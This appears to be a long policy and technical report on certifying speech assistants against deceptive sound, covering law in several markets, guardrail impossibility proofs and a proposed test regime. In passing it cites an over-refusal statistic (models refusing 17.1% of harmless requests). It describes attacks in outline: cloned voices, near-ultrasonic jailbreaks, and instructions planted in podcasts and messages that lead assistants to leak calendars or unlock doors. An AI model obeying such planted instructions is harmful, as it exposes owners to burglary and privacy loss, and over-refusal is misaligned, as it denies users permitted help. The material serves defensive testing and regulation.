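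California goes further than federal law. Since 2020 it has required connected devices to have "reasonable" security features suited to what they do. That arguably requires some protection for a speaker that opens doors, but the law doesn't specify how much. Device makers also aren't responsible under the law for unaffiliated apps that users choose to install, so a phone maker would not be responsible for another company's assistant that a user added. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so an owner whose home is burgled can't use it to sue.

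The federal government also planned a voluntary security label for connected devices, the US Cyber Trust Mark, which the Federal Communications Commission approved in 2024. The scheme requires laboratory testing against criteria based on NIST's work, including access control and software updates, but no test of deceptive sound. The label is open to smart speakers but not smartphones. A presidential order in June 2025 called for connected devices supplied to the government to carry the label by 4 January 2027. UL Solutions, the company leading the scheme, withdrew in December 2025, before any product had received the label.

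Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress for broader powers, none of them law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, while the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

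The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, could matter most to people living with an assistant, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A guest whose bag disappeared after an assistant opened the window might have a claim, but the assistant's owner might not count as a third party. All three proposals concern frontier AI, so they might not cover a smart speaker running a small model.

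### The United Kingdom

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act covers smart speakers and smartphones. Since April 2024, it has required makers to avoid default passwords that are shared between devices or easy to guess, tell people how to report security problems, and state how long they will provide security updates.

These rules address common and serious weaknesses, but they barely cover speech. A four-digit PIN chosen by the owner would satisfy the password rule, even if the smart speaker allowed unlimited guesses. A speaker could also comply if it had no voice check and unlocked the door for anyone who told it to.

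Makers assess themselves and provide a statement of compliance. The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the rules and can order recalls and impose fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The maximum percentage is higher than under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but the UK regulator has far fewer requirements to enforce.

The UK also published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. ETSI based its 13 principles on the code, which is as vague about testing as they are. No regulator can fine a company for ignoring the code.

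Misleading claims are riskier for makers. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court. Like the FTC, the authority would have a stronger case against a company that advertised protection from cloned voices than against one that never mentioned them.

### China's limits on refusals

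China has official numerical limits for a language model's answers, while the EU, the US and the UK do not. The limits are in a 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which supports the security assessments that providers carry out before offering certain services to the public. Providers have to test the model on at least 300 questions that it should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

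A model fails the second limit if it refuses too often. The models that Feng and colleagues tested refused an average of 17.1% of harmless requests even with no added defence, so the average model would have failed on those questions. The Chinese test uses different questions, which partly reflect the government's restrictions on political speech. The limits apply to ordinary questions, so a model could meet them and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

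Singapore has a voluntary label for connected devices, and its highest level requires an approved laboratory to try to break into the product. This test could give buyers of a smart speaker better evidence than a self-assessment, although the scheme sets no specific limit for spoken attacks.

### Two attacks in three markets

Suppose a burglar plays a clone of the owner's voice and the smart speaker unlocks the door. In the EU, the maker would have to report the attack once it had reliable evidence, and after December 2027 a regulator could also penalise the maker for inadequate access control. In the US, the maker would have no general duty to report the flaw to a federal regulator. In the UK, the speaker might still comply fully with the product security law.

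In the phone assistant example, someone hides an instruction in a podcast that makes the assistant email its owner's calendar to a stranger. In the EU, the company might have to notify an incident response team within 24 hours and a data protection authority within 72. Addleshaw Goddard recommends coordinating these reports so that they are consistent. UK data protection law has a similar 72-hour rule, so the phone's owner may get more help from privacy law than from product law. US states have their own breach laws, but these usually cover details such as identity and bank account numbers, so they might not cover a stolen calendar.

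| Question | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does product law require the speaker to resist a cloned voice? | In general terms, from December 2027 | "Reasonable" security in some states | No |
| Does product law require the phone assistant to resist planted instructions? | In general terms, from December 2027 | "Reasonable" security in some states | No |
| Must an outside body assess the speaker? | Yes, unless the maker uses a recognised standard or scheme | No | No |
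| Must an outside body assess the phone assistant? | Probably not | No | No |
| Must the maker report an exploited flaw, even if no personal data leaks? | Yes, within 24 hours | No general duty | No general duty |
| Can a regulator act on false security claims? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of these rules don't cover jailbreaks, because the user has permission to use the assistant and no personal data leaks. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act may require the model's provider to test for dangerous answers, but only if the model is large enough. The maker of a cheap speaker that runs a smaller model could comply with all the product security rules described here even if the speaker explained how to make a weapon.

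## Can a certificate stay valid when attacks and models keep changing?

A laboratory test of a smart speaker applies only to the version tested. Within months, the maker may have replaced the language model on its servers, rewritten the model's instructions and connected it to new tools, with no visible change to the speaker. A new attack can also make a certificate out of date even if the product hasn't changed. Retesting after each update deals with the changed product but not with the new attack, so certifiers need more than one remedy. NIST has gone further, using a mathematical proof to argue that AI security should not rely on one-off approval.

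### The proof behind NIST's announcement

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of its 2025 classification of attacks. According to the announcement, no finite set of guardrails (rules and filters that keep a model from producing forbidden content) is "universally robust", so companies need to keep looking for weaknesses and fixing them.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) starts with an idealised system that accepts text of any length and has unlimited computing power. The company's policy makes some prompts unacceptable, and there are infinitely many of these because an attacker can always lengthen one by adding harmless text. Vassilev also defines a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the program can verify. The theorem is that for every checker, there is a true statement it will never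 accept, whatever proof anyone offers.

The argument uses statements of the form "every program that outputs *x* is longer than a million bits", where *x* is an unacceptable prompt. Only finitely many programs are a million bits or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts. Suppose the checker accepted a proof of the statement for some *x*. A short program could then find and output such an *x* by trying every prompt and every proof in turn. The program would need about 20 bits to store the number one million and, say, 10,000 bits of fixed code. Its total length would be about 10,020 bits, which contradicts the statement the checker accepted. The checker therefore accepts none of these statements, although infinitely many are true. Gregory Chaitin used the same reasoning in 1974 to prove a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness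 theorem.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow. The statement the checker can't verify is about the length of the shortest program that outputs the prompt, not about whether a guardrail will block it. A guardrail that refuses every request is a finite rule that stops every adversarial prompt. It would make the assistant useless, but it shows that the claim must also require the guardrail to let harmless requests through.

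A second theorem covers real systems, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, a perfect filter exists in principle. It could be a table listing every prompt with the right verdict, but the table would be too large for anyone to build. The obstacle for real assistants is therefore the number of prompts rather than a limit on what can be proved.

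*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on Vassilev's work and has a similar gap. Its unprovable statement is that a behaviour complies with the policy and that no short program outputs it. The second part alone makes the statement unprovable, even if compliance is easy to check. The result also concerns good behaviour that a verifier fails to approve, not attacks that get through.

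### No perfect guardrail, but useful tests

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, identify when a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite string, such a guard exists only if an algorithm can always decide whether an output is forbidden. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases, but not for a rule against programs that would do something harmful when run. Under such a rule, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes.

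"Infinitely many" doesn't mean "often". Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks every forbidden output and almost never blocks a permitted one, although no general method can construct it. Attackers don't follow a fixed pattern, however, so the researchers also give a lower bound on the average loss each time someone uses the system:

expected loss ≥ *α* × *σ* × *λ*

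Here *α* is the probability that the user is an attacker, *σ* is the probability that the attack succeeds, and *λ* is the minimum cost of a successful attack. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, 5% of attacks succeed and each success costs at least €2,000. The expected loss is at least one cent per request, or €73 a year for a household that makes 20 requests a day. A test can estimate *σ* for known attacks. No theorem fixes it at 5%, so a better defence can reduce it, and a spending limit can reduce *λ*. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate, a pattern of use and an adversary, as a good test protocol does.

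*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that no test can clear. The program searches for an even number that is not the sum of two primes and opens a safe if it finds one, so it is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. It passes every test of up to a million steps. But in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, such cases were "adversarial rather than typical". The paper also proves that watching a program will eventually reveal any forbidden action, but that no checkable set of rules can clear every safe program.

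That is a better mathematical argument for monitoring than Vassilev's, but a monitor that only reports an action after it happens can't prevent it. Amer and colleagues prove that if a monitor observes every action and can stop each one, it can enforce a ban on named actions exactly. "Never unlock the door without the PIN" is such a rule if ordinary software checks the PIN. A certificate for that check could stay valid through many changes of language model, as long as the model still can't bypass the check.

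Vassilev's theorem can't show that updating works, because an updated set of guardrails is still finite. The evidence for updating comes from experiments, in which adaptive attacks beat defences that had passed fixed tests. Vassilev's practical advice is nonetheless sensible: employ people to search for new attacks, update the guardrails, limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. That is harder when one recording works on a million speakers, because the attacker has to find it only once.

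### The case against fixed tests

When a laboratory publishes its attack recordings, a maker can train its assistant to refuse those recordings without making it much safer. The laboratory can detect this by testing the assistant on new attacks of the same kind. If the published attacks succeed 2% of the time and the new ones 20%, the 2% rate mostly reflects training on the published recordings.

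Keeping the test recordings secret helps, but less than it would for a product that works offline. A cloud assistant sends what it hears to its maker's servers, so the maker receives the secret test the first time a laboratory runs it. The laboratory could make the test harder to spot by buying speakers anonymously and mixing attacks with ordinary requests. Another drawback of secrecy is that a maker that fails can't dispute a result based on recordings it has never heard. As a fair compromise, the laboratory could show the maker the attacks that succeeded and replace them in the next test.

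Published attacks also become outdated. Releasing a new edition of a test each year keeps it current but makes results harder to compare. If attacks succeed 4% of the time in one edition and 9% in the next, either the assistant has become less robust or the new attacks are stronger. Running both editions on the same version of the assistant would show which.

Some certifiers already update their attacks more often than that. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, uses more than 5,000 attack scenarios and adds to them every quarter, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). A January 2026 revision added controls for voice. Mindgard, which sells testing for this standard, cautions that the 5,000 scenarios include many versions of the same attack, so a voice agent's maker should ask how many are relevant to speech.

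The objection that certificates give false comfort is harder to answer. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) argues that the Cyber Resilience Act requires a product to be assessed when it reaches the market, and again only after a substantial modification. An AI agent might find a flaw the following week for about $100, and the product would then be exploitable while its certificate stayed the same. The paper cites an analysis of 3,549 software flaws and their exploits, in which the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025.

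That analysis covers only flaws for which someone had an exploit, so it doesn't mean that attackers use half of all flaws immediately. It also concerns conventional software, and Mayoral-Vilches explicitly leaves out attacks on AI products, such as prompt injection. The author works for Alias Robotics, which develops the kind of continuous AI defence that the paper recommends. The Act also goes beyond a one-time assessment, since it requires makers to fix flaws throughout the support period. Still, the main point applies to speech assistants, because a smart speaker that passed every test in January may be easy to fool in June if someone has published a better attack.

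Old tests remain useful as a minimum. A speaker that unlocks the door for a recording of its owner is unsafe, however many newer attacks exist, and a burglar will probably try the recording first. Passing the minimum shouldn't entitle a maker to advertise its assistant as secure. A more accurate claim would list the attacks tested, the assistant's version and the test date.

### Retesting after a change

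The US government has long certified software that keeps changing. NIST's Cryptographic Module Validation Program checks the hardware and software that encrypt data, and federal agencies have to buy validated products. Each certificate applies to a named version in a named operating environment. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) explains that if the maker patches a flaw, the old version is still validated but the patched one isn't. NIST still strongly recommends patching first and then asking a laboratory to test the new version quickly, and it has a faster process for patches that fix published flaws.

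A strict rule can therefore make the certified version less secure than the patched one. NIST calls this a dilemma for federal users, who need prompt patches to stay ahead of attackers but must use validated products.

ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that a full validation under the current standard, FIPS 140-3, takes 18 to 30 months and can easily cost more than $200,000. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel module shows that it waited 250 days for the review to begin and spent at least 341 days in the process altogether. An assistant updated every week would have changed 48 times in that period. Most of those updates wouldn't qualify for the faster process for security patches, because new features and routine model changes don't fix published flaws.

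Vassilev, Souppaya and Barker (2023) wrote in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that fixes and patches had "outpaced NIST's validation model". A later draft of the guide, by Celi, Calis and colleagues, shows how laboratories could submit test evidence in a standard form that software can help to review. This approach would suit speech tests whose outcomes can be recorded, such as whether a lock opened.

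Commercial certifiers give themselves more discretion. Under UL Solutions' *Service Terms for AI Safety Certificate Services* (2026), a maker must notify UL whenever it changes the product, or the certificate becomes invalid. UL then decides whether the change needs another assessment. An assistant updated weekly would require about 156 notices over the certificate's three years. The certificate also doesn't cover products that incorporate the certified one, so if a speaker maker rents a certified model, its speaker is still uncertified.

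Certifiers could reduce this burden by defining in advance which changes matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that each certificate specify the model version, the safety settings and how people access the system, and set clear criteria for when a change requires a new evaluation. For a speech assistant, I would expect those criteria to include a new language model, a new tool and any change to the voice check's threshold, but not minor content updates such as a new joke.

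A maker might also show that an update changed only what it was supposed to change. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) provides a statistical method in which the maker declares which behaviours the update will affect, and the tester estimates how often anything else changed. If nothing else changed, 451 samples are enough to certify that undeclared changes affect no more than 2% of cases, with at most a 5% chance of passing an update that exceeds this limit. Any method with the same error limits would need at least 149 samples to certify an update with no undeclared changes.

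This works for ordinary requests but needs care with attacks. If attackers make some kinds of request 50 times as often as ordinary users do, the 2% limit for ordinary use allows up to 50 × 2% = 100% for attackers, which is no limit. The tester therefore has to include attack recordings in the samples. Even then, an update that changes nothing leaves every old weakness in place.

### Expiry dates and surveillance

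An expiry date forces a new test even when the product hasn't changed. Under *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, evidence comes up for review when its validity period ends or when something it depends on changes, whichever comes first.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) recommends the approach of DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, under which approval lapses after a relevant change unless the applicant shows that it still holds. The paper claims that no current AI governance instrument specifies when it expires and who must start the review. That claim seems too strong for certificates, since UL's certificate has an expiry date, ends early if the maker hides a change, and makes the maker responsible for reporting changes.

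AIUC-1 certificates last 12 months, and holders must pass technical tests every quarter to keep them. If a new attack appears at a random time, the next quarterly test will be about six weeks away on average, compared with 18 months if the product were tested only when a three-year certificate expired. But a maker that updates its assistant weekly could release a dozen versions between quarterly tests. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* puts the typical time to become certified at roughly four to ten weeks, far less than a cryptographic validation takes.

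The speed may partly reflect a less demanding assessment, because AIUC-1 leaves the details of the attack tests to the auditor and the company. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and prices insurance based on the results, which critics see as a conflict of interest. Its founders reply that AIUC has a reason to be strict because it earns less commission if the AI agents it insures cause losses. Mindgard notes that AIUC has not published what happens when a company fails a quarterly test, which buyers who rely on the certificate would need to know.

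Expiry has less effect on products that people already own. Since 21 September 2026, US agencies have had to choose products validated under FIPS 140-3 for new purchases, but they can keep using products recently validated under the older standard in existing systems, according to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*. Similarly, owners will keep using a speaker after its certificate expires, and few will check the date. If the risk is serious, the maker may need to switch off voice unlocking until the speaker passes testing again.

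Surveillance can cover this gap if it includes attacks on the product. UL schedules surveillance every year, but only to confirm that the maker has adequate processes, so an assistant could keep its certificate without anyone testing it against a new attack. A market surveillance authority could instead buy a speaker anonymously and attack whichever version the maker's servers are running that day. The maker would find it hard to give the authority a safer version than its customers get. Reports of exploited flaws could help the authority choose which speakers to buy first.

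### Certifying the maker as well as the product

A certificate for the maker's processes can stay valid through weekly updates because it doesn't depend on a particular version of the assistant. UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) describe one such scheme, which can use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. UL may ask for the company's risk assessments, governance policies, and records of how it developed and validated its models. A company with good records should be quicker to notice that an update has made its assistant easier to fool.

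But good processes can still produce a vulnerable smart speaker. A company might carefully document its tests and fix every flaw they reveal, but never think of playing a cloned voice. A product test would catch a speaker that accepts clones. A careless company could also release a speaker that withstands this year's attacks, then make it vulnerable with the next update. A process audit would have a better chance than a product test of catching that carelessness.

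The right balance between certifying the product and certifying the maker's process depends on the part of the assistant. The software that checks a PIN before unlocking a door rarely changes and has a clear right answer, so a product certificate suits it well. The language model changes often and has no finite list of right answers, so its certificate has to depend more on how the maker tests each update. An auditor can test that process directly, for example by giving the maker a trial update with a known weakness and seeing whether the maker's checks stop the release.

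## What would a full testing regime for speech assistants look like?

No standard fully tests whether a speech assistant can withstand deceptive sound, but most of the parts of such a test exist. Security evaluators have a method for scoring attackers, acoustics laboratories can reproduce the noise of a busy room, and certifiers of voice checks set a separate limit for each type of fake. The regime described here combines these parts in seven steps: list what the assistant can do, set attacker levels, choose attacks, fix the test bench, invite experts to attack, set pass marks and publish the results. The combination and all numbers labelled "illustrative" are proposals with no official standing. Parts borrowed from existing documents appear under those documents' names.

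### What each action could lead to

The laboratory first lists everything the assistant can do and the worst realistic result of each action. ETSI's draft for home assistants requires manufacturers to grade harmful functions as Low, Medium or High, which is a good start. The laboratory should also include financial loss, which the draft leaves out.

The grading should also account for chains of actions. If the owner once texted the door PIN to a cleaner, a stranger who gets the smart speaker to read that message aloud can then open the door. Unless the speaker withholds such codes, reading messages should get the same grade as unlocking, even if it would be graded Medium on its own.

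Owners connect new devices to a speaker after they buy it, so each test result should apply to a single function and not to the whole speaker. A speaker that fails the door test could still be sold with voice unlocking switched off.

### Scoring the attacker

Common Criteria (2022), an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, provides a way to set attacker levels. Evaluators score each attack on five factors, and the total is the "attack potential" needed to carry it out.

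| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 (up to a day), 1 (a week), 2 (two weeks), 4 (a month), rising to 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman), 3 (proficient), 6 (expert), 8 (experts in several fields) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public), 3 (restricted), 7 (sensitive), 11 (critical) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access), 1 (easy), 4 (moderate), 10 (difficult) |
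| Equipment | 0 (standard), 4 (specialised), 7 (bespoke), 9 (several bespoke kinds) |

A total score of 0 to 9 is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. A product claimed to resist Moderate attackers fails if any attack scoring 19 or less works against it.

These are illustrative scores for some attacks on a smart speaker:

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total |
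|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour shouts a command | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burglar plays a recording of the owner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Burglar clones the owner's voice | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Specialists develop a near-ultrasonic command | 4 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Someone plays a ready-made near-ultrasonic file | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Even a cloned voice is a Basic attack on this scale, so a laboratory should test for clones at the lowest level. The last two rows show the same attack before and after someone publishes a working file. ETSI's *Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025) warns developers that, for this reason, a system that resists High attackers when it goes on sale may later resist only Basic ones.

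The same document links the scores to the assurance levels used in EU certification. A product can reach the top level, "high", if the easiest attack that works against it scores 14. A speaker that opened the door for a newly developed near-ultrasonic command could still earn a "high" rating, based on the scores above.

### Where the scoring fits speech badly

Many attacks on speech assistants work only some of the time, and the Common Criteria method doesn't directly account for luck. Its worked example suggests counting the low odds of a single attempt only through the time that repeated attempts take. In the example, a terminal accepts PINs of at least four digits, with no repeated digits or simple sequences, which leaves 5,026 possible four-digit codes. An attacker can enter 60 an hour and will find the right one after about 42 hours on average. The attack needs no skill or special equipment,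 so it scores just 1 point.

The same conversion works for sound. Suppose a recording opens a door on 0.1% of tries and the tries are independent, so an attacker needs 1,000 tries on average. At one try a minute, this takes about 17 hours, and the attack scores 1. If the speaker allows only three tries a day, 1,000 tries take about 333 days. The attack then scores 19 for time and 10 for the window of opportunity, and the total of 29 is rated Beyond High.

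But a thief who tries three times at each of 333 houses can also expect to open one door. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes standards for secure devices, points to this weakness in slides on applying the scoring to connected products: "Scaling of attacks is catastrophic". It also notes that the method hardly considers attacks with several parts, such as the one that starts with a text to the cleaner.

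The proposed regime therefore uses a score to determine which attacks a function has to withstand, and a limit on the success rate to determine whether it withstood them. Smart-card evaluators score how hard an attack is to find separately from how hard it is to repeat, and speech laboratories should do the same. An attack that is hard to find but trivial to repeat deserves urgent attention, because one leaked file is enough to spread it.

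Evaluators may adjust the Common Criteria point values for a particular technology, and doing so is normal practice. The values have no mathematical proof. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) adapts them for one kind of hardware, but nobody has yet published a version for speech.

### Choosing the attacks

For each function, the laboratory tests every known type of attack that scores at or below the chosen level. Common Criteria groups weaknesses into bypassing, tampering, direct attacks, monitoring and misuse. Three of these categories suggest tests that a laboratory might otherwise forget.

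One form of bypassing exploits the delay between an access check and the action it permits. To test for this, the laboratory could have the owner pass a voice check to hear the day's appointments, then play a planted command two minutes later. Direct attacks include guessing a spoken PIN, and evaluators have to confirm for themselves how many guesses the product allows. Misuse covers instructions too burdensome for owners to reasonably follow. A speaker that requires a 12-digit code for every request might pass in the laboratory, but people would probably switch the code off at home.

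Evaluators at the two lowest Common Criteria levels don't have to know about attacks described only in conference papers or university theses. That rule doesn't suit speech assistants well, because researchers have published many of the known attacks in such papers and theses. I would require a search of the research literature at every level.

Each type of attack should include fresh recordings and a version adapted to the product's defences.

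### The test bench

ETSI's *Methods and procedures for evaluating performance of voice-controlled devices and functions* (2026) covers "far talk" assistants, which people address from across a room. Although its keywords include accessibility and usability but not security, a laboratory equipped for its tests would be a sensible place to start. For background noise, ETSI's standard ES 202 396-1 includes requirements for the test room and a loudspeaker arrangement, and an ETSI specification (2020) adds microphone set-ups for hands-free devices.

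The near-ultrasonic jailbreak experiments are an example of a small test setup for attacks. Ling and colleagues worked in a room with 36 to 38 decibels of background noise, then played office, restaurant, park and street sounds through a second loudspeaker at 50 and 60 decibels. The non-refusal score against Grok-4 stayed between 0.72 and 0.78, so noise gave little protection. But all the spoken requests used one synthetic female voice, so the experiments didn't test whether other voices would work as well.

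A fuller bench might use these illustrative settings:

| Condition | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Room | Furnished living room, tiled kitchen, hallway with the attacker outside the front door | 3 |
| Distance | 1, 2 and 4 metres | 3 |
| Angle | Facing the assistant, side-on | 2 |
| Loudspeaker | Phone, television, hi-fi speaker that reaches 22 kHz | 3 |
| Background noise | 37, 50 and 60 decibels | 3 |
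| Language | Five of those the maker supports | 5 |
| Accent | Four in each language | 4 |

That makes 3,240 combinations. Running 300 trials of a single attack in each, at 20 seconds a trial, would take 225 days. The laboratory could instead spread 200 trials at random across the combinations to see which settings help the attacker, then run the main test in the settings that help most. The main test needs new trials, because a setting can appear to help the attacker by chance. If an attack rarely works, the laboratory can compare how often it partly succeeds, by waking the assistant or getting the command transcribed correctly.

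Averaging over all the settings would be easier, but it would make the product look more secure than it is, because a burglar can choose where to stand. Averaging would also hide the effects of particular accents.

Consumer loudspeakers behave erratically above about 17 kHz, so the laboratory should measure what each one emits. Otherwise an assistant might pass an ultrasonic test in which hardly any ultrasound reached it. The laboratory also has to play ordinary requests under the same conditions. If the assistant can't understand them, the verdict should be INDETERMINATE, which ETSI provides for. ETSI also expects the report to explain what went wrong.

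### A period of open attack

Planned tests find only the weaknesses that somebody anticipated. Common Criteria lets evaluators add unplanned tests if they record them. The proposal goes further and gives experts a fixed period to attack the product however they like. For example, three people with skills in acoustics, language models and smart-home software could spend two weeks on it. They should know how the defences work, as Nasr and colleagues recommend for text models.

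The experts write down each step of any attack they find so that someone else can repeat it on another speaker of the same model. The laboratory then measures how often the attack succeeds on the bench and scores it. Suppose one expert needed the full two weeks and some confidential details from the maker, but only ordinary equipment. The attack would score 2 for time, 6 for expertise, 3 for knowledge, 1 for easy access and 0 for equipment. The total of 12 is Enhanced-Basic, so the attack would count against any function that has to resist attacks at that level.

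Scoring what the experts find addresses a common and fair objection from makers, that determined specialists will break almost anything. Without a score, one clever trick would be enough to fail any product. Two weeks is a short time, so if the experts find nothing, the report should state how many hours they spent and what they tried.

### Testing the whole product

The pass mark should apply to what the finished product does. If a model follows a planted instruction to open a lock, it may do no harm if the product also requires a PIN. The product may also have a flaw elsewhere even when the model behaves well in isolation, as in the attack on Gemini's notifications.

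Confirmation steps need tests with people, because owners may approve requests absent-mindedly. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro followed 69% of planted instructions. If owners absent-mindedly approved 5% of the resulting requests (an illustrative figure), the attack would succeed on about 0.69 × 0.05 = 3.5% of tries. That is a great improvement, but the rate is still far too high for requests to unlock a front door.

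The multiplication is also valid only if the two failures are independent, and an attacker will try to make them happen together. An instruction worded like a routine question could fool both the model and the owner. The laboratory should therefore run the complete attack on volunteers who are busy with something else and have already answered a dozen harmless confirmation requests that day.

Permissions are easier to check. ETSI's draft requires that users be able to revoke any permission they have granted. The tester can give a guest permission to unlock the door, revoke it, and then play the guest's voice asking to unlock it. The tester should also check whether the same request succeeds by another route, such as a message or a saved routine.

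The strongest argument for testing the model separately is that product tests can miss how much security depends on one barrier. If the model obeys most planted instructions and only the PIN check prevents a burglary, a single software bug could expose every customer. The laboratory should report the model's results alongside the product's, without setting a separate pass mark for them.

### Pass marks that depend on harm

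Since one limit can't suit both music and door locks, the limits should vary with harm. One simple way to set them is to hold the average loss from each attempted attack constant:

limit on success rate = tolerated loss per attempt / loss if the attack succeeds

If a regulator tolerates an average loss of €2 per attempted attack, it can allow an attack that costs the victim €20 to succeed 10% of the time, and one that costs €2,000 to succeed 0.1% of the time. Money is a crude measure of harm, though. Few people would put a price on finding a stranger in their child's bedroom, and a regulator may reasonably want a stricter limit for any attack that threatens people's safety.

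The potential harm should also determine how capable an attacker the tests assume. Common Criteria gives no points for motivation, but it notes that valuable targets attract attackers willing to acquire more skill and equipment. *Guidelines on a sectoral cybersecurity assessment* (2025), a European standard, connects risk, attack potential and common security levels. A methodology from ENISA also uses attack potential to select security and assurance levels, but neither document gives limits for deceptive sound.

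The formula ignores how many homes one broadcast can reach. I think the better rule for dangerous functions is that no broadcast sound should be able to trigger them on its own, whatever its measured success rate. Requiring the owner to type a PIN on their phone would satisfy that rule.

Each pass mark also needs a limit on how often the product refuses its owner.

### Example: music, messages and a front door

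Suppose a smart speaker plays music, reads messages and unlocks the front door. Every figure in this table is illustrative:

| | Play music | Read messages | Unlock the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result | Loud music at 3 a.m. | Stranger hears private messages | Burglary |
| Assumed loss | €20 | €200 | €2,000 |
| Attacks it must resist | Basic (0–9) | Up to Enhanced-Basic (0–13) | Up to Moderate (0–19) |
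| Types of attack in the main test | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Trials of each type | 100 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Successes allowed for each type | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Above 10% | Above 1% | Above 0.1% |
| Owner's requests refused, at most | 2% | 5% | 10% |

For music, the laboratory plays a command in a television advertisement and another hidden in nonsense words. For messages, it plays recordings and clones of the owner's voice, and plants instructions in text and voice messages. For the door, it repeats the message attacks and adds near-ultrasonic commands and altered music. Strangers' ordinary voices belong in a separate voice-check test, for which ETSI's draft sets a much tighter limit.

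The near-ultrasonic command scores 17, so at first it counts only against the door function. If someone published a ready-made file for the attack, the score would drop to 1 and the attack would count against all three functions.

The results depend heavily on how the maker designed the unlocking function. If it relies on a voice check that accepts 7% of clones, the most that FIDO's higher grades allow, the laboratory would expect its first success after about 14 tries, or roughly five minutes, and could stop testing then. Because voices are easy to clone, a 0.1% limit would probably rule out voice checks as the only protection for a door, which makers who have advertised hands-free unlocking will dislike.

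A second version sends a prompt to the owner's phone and waits for a typed PIN. Audio cannot supply the PIN, so playing 3,000 clones would reveal little. The laboratory could instead inspect the software that checks the PIN, try each way to bypass it and run perhaps 100 trials to confirm the check works. It would still have to test whether volunteers type the PIN in response to a prompt they did not request. This shorter test rewards makers for choosing a design that is easier to verify.

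Good products can fail under the zero-success rule. A speaker with a true success rate of 0.01%, ten times better than the limit, would still fail about one 3,000-trial test in four. If the maker chose in advance a longer test of 4,750 trials with one success allowed, that speaker's chance of failing on each type of attack would drop to about 8%, with the same confidence in the result. Choosing the longer test only after a failure would be cheating, because it would give a bad speaker a second chance to pass.

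The lockout complicates the main test, since a speaker that stops listening after three failures can't complete 3,000 trials. The laboratory could reset the speaker between tries to measure the success rate, then check the lockout on an unmodified speaker bought from a shop.

### A report that others can repeat

Common Criteria requires test records detailed enough for another evaluator to repeat the tests and get an equivalent result. The records must cover the equipment, the starting conditions, how to trigger and observe the product's response, the expected result, and how to return the product to a known state afterwards. For a speech test, I would add the software version, the loudspeaker's measured output, the position of every device, and the number of trials and successes in each setting.

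The evaluator also has to list weaknesses that were too difficult to exploit to count as failures, along with their scores. This list of "residual vulnerabilities" would be especially useful for speech assistants, because an attack's score can fall quickly. A company that reads about a new ultrasonic tool could check the list to see whether its speaker had passed only because the attack used to be difficult.

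### Is it too expensive?

The main test in the example has 16,400 trials. Screening each of the 11 attacks with 200 trials brings the total to 18,600, which takes about 103 hours at 20 seconds per trial. A machine can run the trials overnight and record whether the lock opened.

Labour costs more than equipment in these tests. If the open attack takes 30 person-days and the rest of the work takes 20, at an assumed €1,000 a day, the total is €50,000, or ten cents per speaker for a company that sells 500,000. These figures are illustrative, and real prices could be much higher, particularly at the first laboratories, which have to build a test bench.

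A fixed time limit can stop the work from expanding. *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), a European standard, supports such planning by defining skill levels for evaluators and estimating the work for each task. But a laboratory may run out of time just as an attack begins to look promising. The laboratory should say in its report when this happens, so that the buyer can judge whether to worry.

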